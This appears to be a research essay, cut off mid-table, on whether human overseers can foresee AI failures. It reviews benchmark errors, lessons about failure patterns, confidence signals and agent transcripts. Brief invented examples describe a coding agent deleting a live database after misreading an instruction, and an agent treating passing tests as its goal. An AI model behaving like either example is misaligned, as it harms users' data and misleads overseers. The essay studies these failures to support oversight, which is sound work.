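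Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text.

These failures look absurd partly because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would seem shocking in such a capable system. The test therefore shows that current models can fail on easy questions, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on the easy questions people normally ask, which is probably less often than on the test.

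Other recent tests also found the mismatch in images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer and found consistent weaknesses. *StateSight* (2026) gave 30 adults the same 60 visual puzzles about spatial arrangement and classed a puzzle as easy if at least 80% of them solved it. It used these results to separate puzzles that are hard only for models from those that are also hard for people. The models' most common error was misreading the picture.

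*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, found that the models answered nearly every question correctly. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about conditional probabilities or involved scientific knowledge that was still changing. A geneticist would probably expect errors on both kinds of question. Different companies' models also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have revealed those errors.

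How hard a task is for people therefore seems to predict some of current models' text errors fairly well, but not how well they read images. The evidence for this difference is thin, because one part comes from a single multiple-choice test in one specialty and the other from questions that researchers designed to expose models' weaknesses. A better test would take a random sample of the tasks people give to models, measure how hard each one is for people, and see where the models fail.

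### Are rarer errors harder to foresee?

When a model errs less often, a larger share of warnings are false alarms, even if the overseer is equally skilled. An overseer who flagged GPT-3.5's answers at random would have been right 45% of the time on the questions Steyvers and colleagues selected, but would be right only about 3% of the time with a model that gets 3% of questions wrong.

Knowing about the weakness with images helps only a little. About 58% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* include an image, and at least 73% of the wrong answers were on those questions, so questions with an image had about twice the error rate of those without. If the same ratio holds for a model that answers 97% of the questions correctly, the model gets about 4% of the image questions and 2% of the others wrong. An overseer who warned about every image would be correct about one time in 26. A narrower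 rule, such as doubting answers that depend on counting or spatial position, would work better.

When a model is inconsistent, an overseer can predict only how often it will fail, as with a malfunction, because nothing in the question shows which attempt will fail. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of twelve models for automating medical assessment, found that several looked excellent on one run and failed completely on another.

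Inconsistency also makes casual testing misleading. If a model fails at a task one time in ten, a person who tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing no failure. They may then conclude that the model is safe for that task. Rojas points out that small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If a model does each step correctly 97% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has just under a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without an error.

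An unfamiliar error can still be predictable. People would not guess that a system capable of graduate-level mathematics might miscount coffee mugs, but they can be told that it might. Whether teaching people such patterns improves their forecasts is a separate question from how well they forecast without training.

Better expectations also don't always change what people do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared people using an AI tool that made errors on easy tasks with people using one that made errors on hard tasks. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, because such errors make a tool seem less predictable. The kind of error affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but it had no significant effect on their reliance, measured by how much they would bid to use the tool. The difference appeared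 mainly among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI. People who follow AI may already have learned that these systems can fail at easy things.

### Ordinary users and experts

Most of these findings are about ordinary users. Vafa, Zhou, Steyvers and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and most participants were not specialists in the subjects they judged.

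Subject experts have an advantage in detecting a model's errors because they can check its answers against what they know, but it is less clear that they are better at anticipating them. An expert knows which problems are hard for people, and if she assumes the same ones are hard for the model, her expertise could make her more confident in a bad forecast. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which found that access to GPT-4 could make professional management consultants perform worse on a task outside the model's abilities, even though the task looked similar to others it did well. The study measured the quality of the consultants' work, so it can't show whether they didn't expect the errors or didn't catch them.

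People who know AI models well might do better because they have seen more failures. Kelly and colleagues wrote many questions that they thought models might get wrong, then tested them on five models. The share that the models answered correctly would roughly measure how well specialists can foresee errors. A public contest accompanies the test and runs until December 15, 2026. Entrants submit everyday questions that they believe current models get wrong, and the results could show how well they foresee errors too. But entrants can try their questions on a model before submitting them, so only their first guesses would count as forecasts.

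*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, a public game that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini built in August 2023, comes closer to a direct test. Players forecast how well GPT-4 will do on a series of questions. Carlini made the game because many people spoke confidently about what language models could and could not do, often without knowing what the current ones were capable of. The game now carries a warning that newer models probably behave very differently, so doing well on it shows knowledge of GPT-4 as it was at launch.

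Models' forecasts of their own success aren't an easy substitute for expert forecasts either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that all the models tested, from three families, were overconfident when predicting their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them.

Properly comparing users with experts would require giving both groups the same tasks and asking them to estimate the model's probability of success on each before anyone sees an answer. The expert group would need to include both people who know the subject but rarely use the model and people who use the model every day but don't know the subject. Otherwise, either kind of knowledge could explain a good result.

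## Can people be taught a model's failure patterns?

An overseer trying to discover a failure pattern on her own may wait months to see enough examples. If someone else has already found the pattern, she might learn it in a few minutes. But this only works if the pattern is real, its description is accurate, and she can recognize new cases that fit it. Researchers have tested all of this to some extent, mostly with models that are several years old.

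### Simple boundaries and changing models

A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a perfect mental model of an AI's reliability as a function that sorts every possible input into "trust" or "don't trust". Real users build a rough version of this function over many interactions.

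In related experiments from the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that people learn simple error boundaries better than complicated ones. For example, "it fails on scanned invoices" is easier to learn than "it fails on scanned invoices longer than three pages, unless they are in English". Language models are inconsistent, which makes their error boundaries even harder to learn.

A model update can also make what people have learned useless. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, all on tasks that involve dates. An overseer who has learned this checks every such task and catches all 100 errors. The developer then releases a more accurate model that makes only 50 errors, none of them on tasks that involve dates. If the overseer still checks only the date tasks, she catches none of the 50, so the more accurate model causes more harm. Bansal and colleagues argue that developers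 should keep updates compatible with what users have come to expect.

### Turning errors into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that automatically finds patterns and prepares lessons about them. They first recorded how people did a task alone and when people chose, without guidance, to rely on an AI. A program then converted each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together.

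Next, the program searched for regions, or clusters of similar examples, in which people would do better by changing their habits. It skipped regions where the AI was often wrong but people already ignored it, because a lesson there would not help. It also looked for regions where the same advice, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it, was right for most examples.

A language model then described each region in words, starting from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program looked for examples that the description fitted badly and had the language model revise the description. For one set of road images, the first description was of highways at night in various weather. It didn't mention that the roads were nearly empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two revisions, the description included the lack of traffic.

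Mozannar and colleagues automated this step because people had struggled with it. In their earlier work, participants studied examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI did badly. Only half did so accurately, and they later performed significantly better than the others.

In each lesson, the participant tried an example and learned whether her answer and the AI's were correct. She then read the description of the region, the advice, and the accuracy rates of people and the AI there. At the end, she repeated the lessons in which she had made a mistake.

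The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an object-detection program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, with help from GPT-3.5.

| Who answered | Traffic lights, correct | Exam questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
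| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the images by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons) but made no difference on the exam questions.

Much of the gain in the image experiment could have come from practice. Another group practiced with feedback on examples from regions that a different program had found, but never saw any descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues infer that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the gain. But with about 50 people in each group, 82.6% and 80.4% are too close to tell apart.

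Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exam result. GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants were, and its explanations sometimes included statements that it could not answer, which already warned people. The comparison group had also had some teaching, because everyone first read a card giving the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on particular kinds of example.

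### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A person can also learn a failure pattern without scoring much higher. Suppose a participant learns to recognize 20 exam questions on which GPT-3.5 is wrong half the time, so she ignores its answers and does all 20 herself. If she does as well as the average person working alone, she gets 10 or 11 right, and GPT-3.5 would have got 10. She has learned something useful about the model, but her score barely changes because she gets about as many of these questions wrong as it does.

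An overseer who can stop an agent or ask an expert needs to know only that the model's answer is likely to be wrong, not what the right answer is. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore reexamined the exam lessons that had failed. They asked whether GPT-3.5 had any patterns worth teaching, whether programs could find them, and whether Mozannar and colleagues had measured the wrong outcome.

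### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to judge whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the pattern ÷ right answers in the pattern

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A pattern contains 120 of the questions, and the model gets 60 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60/200, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 60/60, or 1.0.

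An overseer who warns about exactly the questions in the pattern gets 60 hits and 60 false alarms, and misses 140 failures. Coverage is therefore the best hit rate she can achieve with this pattern alone, and the error ratio is her hits per false alarm.

Improving one number often worsens the other. A broader pattern might contain 600 of the questions and 150 of the errors. This raises coverage to 0.75 but lowers the error ratio to 0.33, so three of every four warnings are false alarms. Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the questions in the pattern wrong. They note that a lower ratio may be enough in medicine, where errors do more harm.

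They then looked for patterns among categories that people had already assigned to the questions. GPT-3.5's error ratio passed the threshold in two of the health subjects in MMLU, which together contained 36.7% of its health errors. In mathematics, every subject passed, so the coverage was 100%, but an overseer would learn from this only to doubt GPT-3.5 on all mathematics. The error ratio doesn't show whether errors are more common within a pattern than in the broader domain.

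The researchers also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still miss nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

The best current models would need a much lower threshold. If a model gets one image question in 26 wrong, as in the earlier estimate from *Humanity's First Exam*, the error ratio for images is only 0.04.

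### Descriptions that miss the point

Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods of finding these known patterns. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the real categories, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and the subject. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged more than 3.25. Stringham and colleagues warn that descriptions rated 3 often leave out something important and can mislead people.

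For example, one real failure pattern was multiplying and dividing fractions. A good description, rated 4, covered problems that mix fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division. A poor one, rated 2, covered complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction". An overseer who learned the poor description would watch the wrong problems.

These ratings are also generous because, for each real pattern, the researchers counted only the description that matched it best and did not penalize a method for also producing false ones. People taught these false descriptions would raise false alarms.

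### A test of anticipation

Stringham and colleagues reused the exam questions and descriptions from the failed lessons in their own user study but measured a different outcome. Twenty people saw 20 questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, practiced with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again.

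Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations (p = 0.0009), which researchers usually consider a large effect. This suggests that people can learn from such lessons even when their exam scores don't improve. But some participants scored as low as 25% afterwards, and the results varied widely by subject.

| Subject of the question | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
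|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions explicitly mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. On the others, people seem to have applied the descriptions too broadly. The lessons listed sociology as a strength of GPT-3.5, and participants may have assumed that this applied to questions about moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. Participants probably made the opposite mistake with statistics and machine learning, where they seem to have applied a warning about quantitative calculations.

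The mistake about moral scenarios is more dangerous for overseers because it leads them to trust the model where they were right to doubt it. Teaching only the model's weaknesses would remove this risk, but people might then assume that anything not on the list is safe.

### How much of the gain was anticipation?

Stringham and colleagues scored people by whether they chose the response that the lessons implied. Someone who correctly expected GPT-3.5 to fail on a question could lose the point if the lessons listed that kind of question as a strength. The scores therefore measure how well people applied the lessons' descriptions, which amounts to anticipating failures only where those descriptions are right. The descriptions came from the method that had done poorly at finding known patterns.

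Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the descriptions, and the correct answer to these was "uncertain". Participants got none of them right before the lessons, when they couldn't have known this, and 63% right afterwards. If these questions counted the same as the others, this change alone raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 20 points among participants without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 points among the rest. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning when the lessons didn't apply, which is useful but different from learning to foresee a failure.

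The remaining gain is probably real but smaller. The simple average of the changes in the 14 named subjects was about 10 points. Some of that could have come from judging the questions a second time or understanding the instructions better, because no untaught group judged the questions twice. But participants got no feedback on the test questions, so repetition can hardly explain a rise from 13% to 87% on global facts.

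Asking people whether they would use the AI is also different from asking whether they expect it to be right. A participant may decline help with simple arithmetic because she can do it herself, or accept help on a hard question because even a doubtful answer is better than her own guess. Stringham and colleagues raise the second possibility as an objection to measuring exam scores, but it also applies to their own measure. Asking participants for the probability that GPT-3.5 would answer correctly would have avoided this problem and shown whether they were well calibrated.

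The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood it. Most overseers would have a stronger reason to pay attention than the online workers did, but they might not have a researcher on hand to answer questions. Each session lasted at most 75 minutes, so the study didn't test whether people would retain the lessons after a week of other work.

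### Patterns in the work of current agents

Agents still often fail at some categories of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These estimates cover August 1 to October 18, 2026.

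If every task without an unaided success counts as a failure, the error ratio is 3.0 for writing model-serving code and 0.27 for monitoring. The ratio for serving code is far above the threshold that Stringham and colleagues used, and the pattern is simple enough to teach in a sentence. The share of failures it covers depends on how common each kind of task is. If agents were given 900 monitoring tasks and 100 serving tasks, they would fail on 189 monitoring tasks and 75 serving tasks. An overseer who expected failures only in serving code would miss 72% of them.

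Some of these failures may not be errors by the agent. If a researcher steps in to save a few minutes, the task can't count as an unaided success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. Interventions are common on long tasks. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

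The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rates partly reflect how well the researchers anticipate failures. If they held back serving tasks that looked hopeless, the agents' success rate across all serving tasks would be even lower. The researchers already have opinions about what agents do badly, and they criticized the agents' research judgment in interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A lesson about serving code might therefore help a newcomer more than someone who assigns such tasks every day.

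Any lesson that includes numbers would need frequent revision. Between March and October 2026, the models' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the models may not have improved that much. Either way, if an overseer had learned in March to warn about every two-to-four-hour task, 23% of her warnings would have been false alarms then, and 46% by October. A lesson that longer tasks are riskier would have lasted better, because longer tasks failed more often in both months.

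## Do uncertainty signals help people see a failure coming?

Lessons about failure patterns describe kinds of cases and go out of date when the model changes. An uncertainty signal, such as a confidence score, a gauge on a windshield or the phrase "I'm not sure", comes from the system itself and can vary from case to case. It could in principle warn an overseer about a failure she was never taught to expect.

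A signal helps only if it rises before failures, stays low otherwise and leads the person to do something useful. Suppose an agent fails on 10 of 1,000 tasks, and a signal rises before 6 of the failures and 50 of the successes. An overseer who pauses every flagged task is right about one time in nine, compared with one time in 100 if she paused tasks at random. But the 944 unflagged tasks still include 4 failures. If she used to catch 7 of the 10 failures by reading every plan, and now reads only the flagged plans, she will catch 6 at most, so she will be a worse overseer even though the signal is informative.

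### Confidence displays in the cockpit

Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, in which the wings or tail stop producing enough lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a computerized aid for detecting and handling ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence. Hopkins cites this work in support of continuous feedback.

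The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. The updates gave them more reason to doubt the aid on some approaches than on others, which knowing only its overall reliability would not have done. These pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. Recovering from a problem already under way could also have prevented stalls, so the lower number doesn't prove that the pilots foresaw the aid's errors.

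In an earlier icing experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing (a status display), and nine had a display that recommended what to do (a command display). Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing was unfamiliar. A confidence score can also be wrong, and a high score on bad advice takes away the pilot's reason to check it.

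### A gauge that is always right

Hopkins gave 17 drivers in the Toronto simulator a seven-level gauge showing how reliable the car's automation was at each moment. The gauge fell to level five at 26 seconds before each failure and crossed a marked threshold, with a beep, at 6 seconds before. The share of drivers who took control before the failure rose from 18% to 94% for the system-limit failure and from 0% to 82% for the malfunction. With a single alert 6 seconds before the failure, only about four in ten drivers had taken control early.

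The instructions may explain some of the difference between the gauge and the alert. Hopkins told drivers with the gauge that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, but told drivers with the alert only that they should take over when it appeared.

More importantly, every fall in the gauge led to a failure, so drivers never experienced a false alarm. Hopkins acknowledges that this made the comparison with the alert unfair. The gauge also warned of a malfunction that had no outside cue, which was easy in the simulator because the experimenter had scheduled the malfunction. A real car would have to detect its own fault 26 seconds before it affected the steering. The result shows that drivers will act early on a signal they have good reason to believe, but it doesn't show that a car can produce such a signal.

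Other displays had mixed effects on drivers' attention. Hopkins describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), in which a similar gauge helped drivers take over faster but led them to do more of a secondary task. In an experiment by Stockert and colleagues (2015), a bar that changed from green to yellow to red cut drivers' braking time by an average of four seconds, and they did less of the secondary task. Some drivers may take a high reading as permission to look away, while others may look up when it falls. Kraft and colleagues (2018) found that drivers with a complicated display of six indicators spent significantly more time watching it than the road.

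### When an alert replaces looking ahead

An accurate signal can improve safety while making people anticipate less. He, Kanaan and Donmez tested this in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* with 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers. Each driver met eight traffic events that an alert person could foresee, such as a line of cars braking behind a slow tractor. The car could handle four of these by itself, but the driver had to intervene in the other four to avoid a collision.

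A third of the drivers had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another third had a capability display, which drew up to four green bars on the road ahead to show how hard the car in front could brake before the cruise control could no longer stop in time. If an event exceeded the automation's limits, the bars turned red and a beep signaled the driver to take over. This signal came only once the event had begun, for example when the brake lights of the car directly ahead came on.

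The 16 drivers with the capability display never acted before an event in 128 opportunities. Their odds of acting or visibly preparing were about a quarter of those for drivers with the basic display. They also looked at the traffic cues later and for less of the time, and spent more time on a touch-screen task.

Yet in the events that required intervention, they kept a larger gap to the vehicle ahead than drivers with the basic display. They could safely wait for a request because the car issued one whenever it was needed and never issued a false one. He et al. suggest that these drivers relied too much on the automation, and note that some prepared to intervene but held off until the request came. On a real road, that strategy would fail the first time the car didn't issue a needed request. Drivers also found the automation more satisfying with this display than with either alternative,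 so their preferences would be a poor basis for choosing a display.

The remaining drivers had the same bars and requests plus a small map of the surrounding traffic, which marked likely conflicts and the paths vehicles might take. Their odds of acting or preparing early were 2.6 times those of drivers with the basic display, but they didn't look at the real cues significantly more. They may have relied partly on the map's predictions instead of anticipating the conflicts themselves.

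The map made drivers readier for trouble in traffic, but there is no clear evidence that it helped them predict which events the car would fail to handle. Across the experiment's three displays, drivers were not significantly more likely to act or prepare early before events that required intervention than before events the car could manage alone.

### Silent failures

A car cannot report low confidence about a pedestrian it has not detected. Wang and colleagues therefore showed drivers what the car had detected and its planned path, without a confidence score. Each of the 48 drivers faced six silent failures while seeing detection boxes, the planned path, both or neither. During a failure, the box around a hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

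None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link. Drivers with the displays rated their situation awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over successfully more often. However, as with the trust ratings in the Volvo experiment, drivers gave these ratings after they knew how each event had ended. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a useful direct effect.

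Showing drivers the planned path, with or without the boxes, significantly raised their trust in the automation, even though the car failed six times in a single drive. It is unclear whether more trust helps drivers when the automation fails that often.

A missing box is also a hard cue to use, because a driver can notice it only after seeing the pedestrian. Drivers had about one second more lead time when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden, for example behind a parked car.

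### How to compute a language model's uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

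Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.28, and exp(−0.28) is 0.76, so the word's uncertainty is 0.24. A program can then color the words whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

| Signal | How to compute it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Record the probability of each token the model writes | During the answer |
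| Highlighting | Color the words with high uncertainty | During or after the answer |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase | Before, with or after the answer |
| Disagreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the meanings of the answers | After several answers, but before anyone acts on them |

Whether a signal helps people anticipate a failure or detect one depends on when they see it. A score on a finished answer can help a reader detect an existing error, while the same score on an agent's plan can help an overseer anticipate what will happen when the plan runs. The developer with the test database could have asked the agent for five plans before letting it carry one out. If two had mentioned the test database and three had not, she would have had a warning almost half an hour before the deletion.

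Asking a model for its confidence before it starts gives the most lead time, but in the 2025 study of programming tasks, models overestimated their chances of success. Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, so a low probability doesn't always indicate an error. A model may assign a low probability to "large" only because "big" would have worked equally well.

Disagreement is especially useful for catching the inconsistent errors that current models still make on easy questions. Suppose a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, at random, so an overseer can't tell from the question which attempt will fail. The overseer asks it five times and doubts the first answer if at least three of the other four disagree with it. This rule would flag about 95% of wrong first answers and only 0.4% of right ones. It requires five times as much computing, and it works for an agent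 only if the repeated attempts have no lasting effects.

### What readers do with the signal

The way a language model expresses uncertainty affects how people respond. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve people's accuracy.

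But hedging can also make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. An overseer who rejects more answers of both kinds is more cautious but no better at predicting errors.

Highlighting has had mixed results too. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues helped programmers finish faster by highlighting the parts of AI-written code that the programmers were likely to edit. That signal predicts what a person will want to change, which can differ from what the model found hard to predict. The paper also cites a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more correct ones.

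Villavicencio and colleagues found the opposite effect. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Half the answers were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. The first group saw no uncertainty signal, and the second saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw highlighted words.

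| Signal | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Highlighting made people agree with the model more, and the estimated increase was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. People may have assumed that unhighlighted words were safe, though the experiment didn't test this. None of the signals significantly changed accuracy.

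People with the diagram clicked on links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no signal, and they searched the web less. Similarly, drivers with the capability display spent less time looking at the traffic cues. However, people with the diagram searched more when the model was wrong than when it was right, a difference that was not significant among people with no signal. They may therefore have directed some of their remaining checking at answers that were wrong.

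The signals may have been poor. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers for which the scores were accurate, and they note that such scores often overstate confidence in wrong answers. They also balanced the questions between high and low uncertainty and between right and wrong answers, which may have left little connection between uncertainty and correctness. The experiment is a fair test of the signals people could get from an ordinary model, but it provides only weak evidence about how much a good signal could help.

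Warren and colleagues tested how readers respond to confidence signals that carry no information. In their experiment, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most also saw a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 0.15 points more accurate than low-confidence ones. They rated right answers more accurate than wrong ones by almost exactly the same amount, so the random signal affected their ratings about as much as correctness did.

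Both effects were small. Even the low-confidence answers were rated 3.62 on average, on the "accurate" side of the scale, so the low-confidence label gave little warning. Each person saw only one answer, so they had no chance to learn that the labels were useless.

People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Two overseers who see "85%" could reasonably act differently unless somebody explains the number.

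Even a signal that people understand can fail to improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted the AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they gained little by rejecting its advice. An overseer who can pause an agent or ask a specialist can make better use of the signal, because she doesn't have to solve the difficult case herself.

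### Confident errors

All these signals come from the model's own output, so they can miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may assign a high probability to the false statement, repeat it every time and report high confidence in it. The five-question rule would miss such errors. Asking a different company's model may not help either, as the medical genetics test showed.

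An early mistake can also make later ones look certain. Once the coding agent has misread the instruction as covering all customer records, the path to the live database follows naturally, so its tokens may have high probabilities. The best place for an uncertainty signal to rise is the plan at 10:02, but the mistake there is a missing word, which a program that highlights doubtful words cannot mark.

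A model that says nothing about its uncertainty adds to the problem because it still sounds confident. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people read statements without hedges as confident ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites the suggestion that models learn to sound certain because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain.

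Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more errors, but it helps least with confident errors. To catch a wrong answer with 98% confidence, an overseer must doubt every answer at or below 98%, which with a good model could include most of the right ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did, so the signal can still be useful, but it can't replace other reasons for doubt, such as a known failure pattern or a mismatch between the plan and the instruction.

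### Does the signal teach people anything?

An overseer who acts early because a gauge has dropped has anticipated the failure, but she may not be able to do so without the gauge. To find out what she has learned, researchers would have to test her without it.

Some results hint that people learn from uncertainty signals. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence judged its overall accuracy more precisely than the others did. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues (2013) showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. These drivers had more time before a collision when the automation failed, and they knew more about how fallible it was. Such knowledge could carry over to a car without the symbol, but knowing how often a system fails doesn't mean a driver can recognize the next failure.

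The studies by He, Wang, Villavicencio and their colleagues all compared groups while the displays were on, so their results can't show whether people learned to anticipate failures or just depended on the displays. Hopkins came closer to testing this by varying the order of the drives, so that some drivers used the gauge first and then drove without it. Comparing their later drives with those of people who had not yet used the gauge would show whether any benefit remained. Before the system-limit failure, the gauge fell as the car approached a visible intersection, so drivers could have learned to connect the two. Before the malfunction, it fell on a straight road, with no visible cue for drivers to learn.

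The same test would be cheap to run with language models. Two groups could study the same recorded tasks and outcomes, but only one would see the model's confidence scores. Both would then forecast failures on new tasks without the scores. If the group that had seen the scores forecast better, it had learned something from them, perhaps by noticing the kinds of task where confidence tended to fall. If it forecast worse, it had probably relied on the scores instead of studying the tasks.

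Making their own forecast before the score appears might help overseers learn, because they would have to look for cues first. They would also need to see whether each task failed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of a model's answers more than its stated confidence does. Without those outcomes, overseers would learn to predict the score. They would get better at expecting failures the model already flags, but would get no practice with the confident errors they have to catch on their own.

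## Can overseers foresee an agent's failure from its transcript?

An agent's transcript can expose mistakes that the model is confident about, because the overseer can compare the agent's actions with its instructions. The transcript contains both, along with the agent's messages, its reasoning and the result of each action, such as an error message.

Some transcript entries are plausible early signs of failure. The agent may restate its goal wrongly, rely on an assumption it hasn't checked, fail repeatedly at the same step, or write that it will take a shortcut. All of these appear in the invented run below. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to find and fix the fault that makes some invoices a cent too high. The fault is that the shop's code rounds the tax on each item separately.

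| Time | Entry in the transcript | What the developer could forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Instruction: find and fix the cause of the extra cent | Only the agent's usual failure rate |
| 2:01 | Reasoning: "My goal is to make the invoice tests pass." | The agent may stop once the tests pass, even if invoices are still wrong |
| 2:03 | Reasoning: "Tax is probably added once, at the end." The agent does not open the tax file | The repair may miss the real cause |
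| 2:04 to 2:12 | Actions: three changes to the code that rounds the final total, with the same test failing each time | The agent is probably looking in the wrong place |
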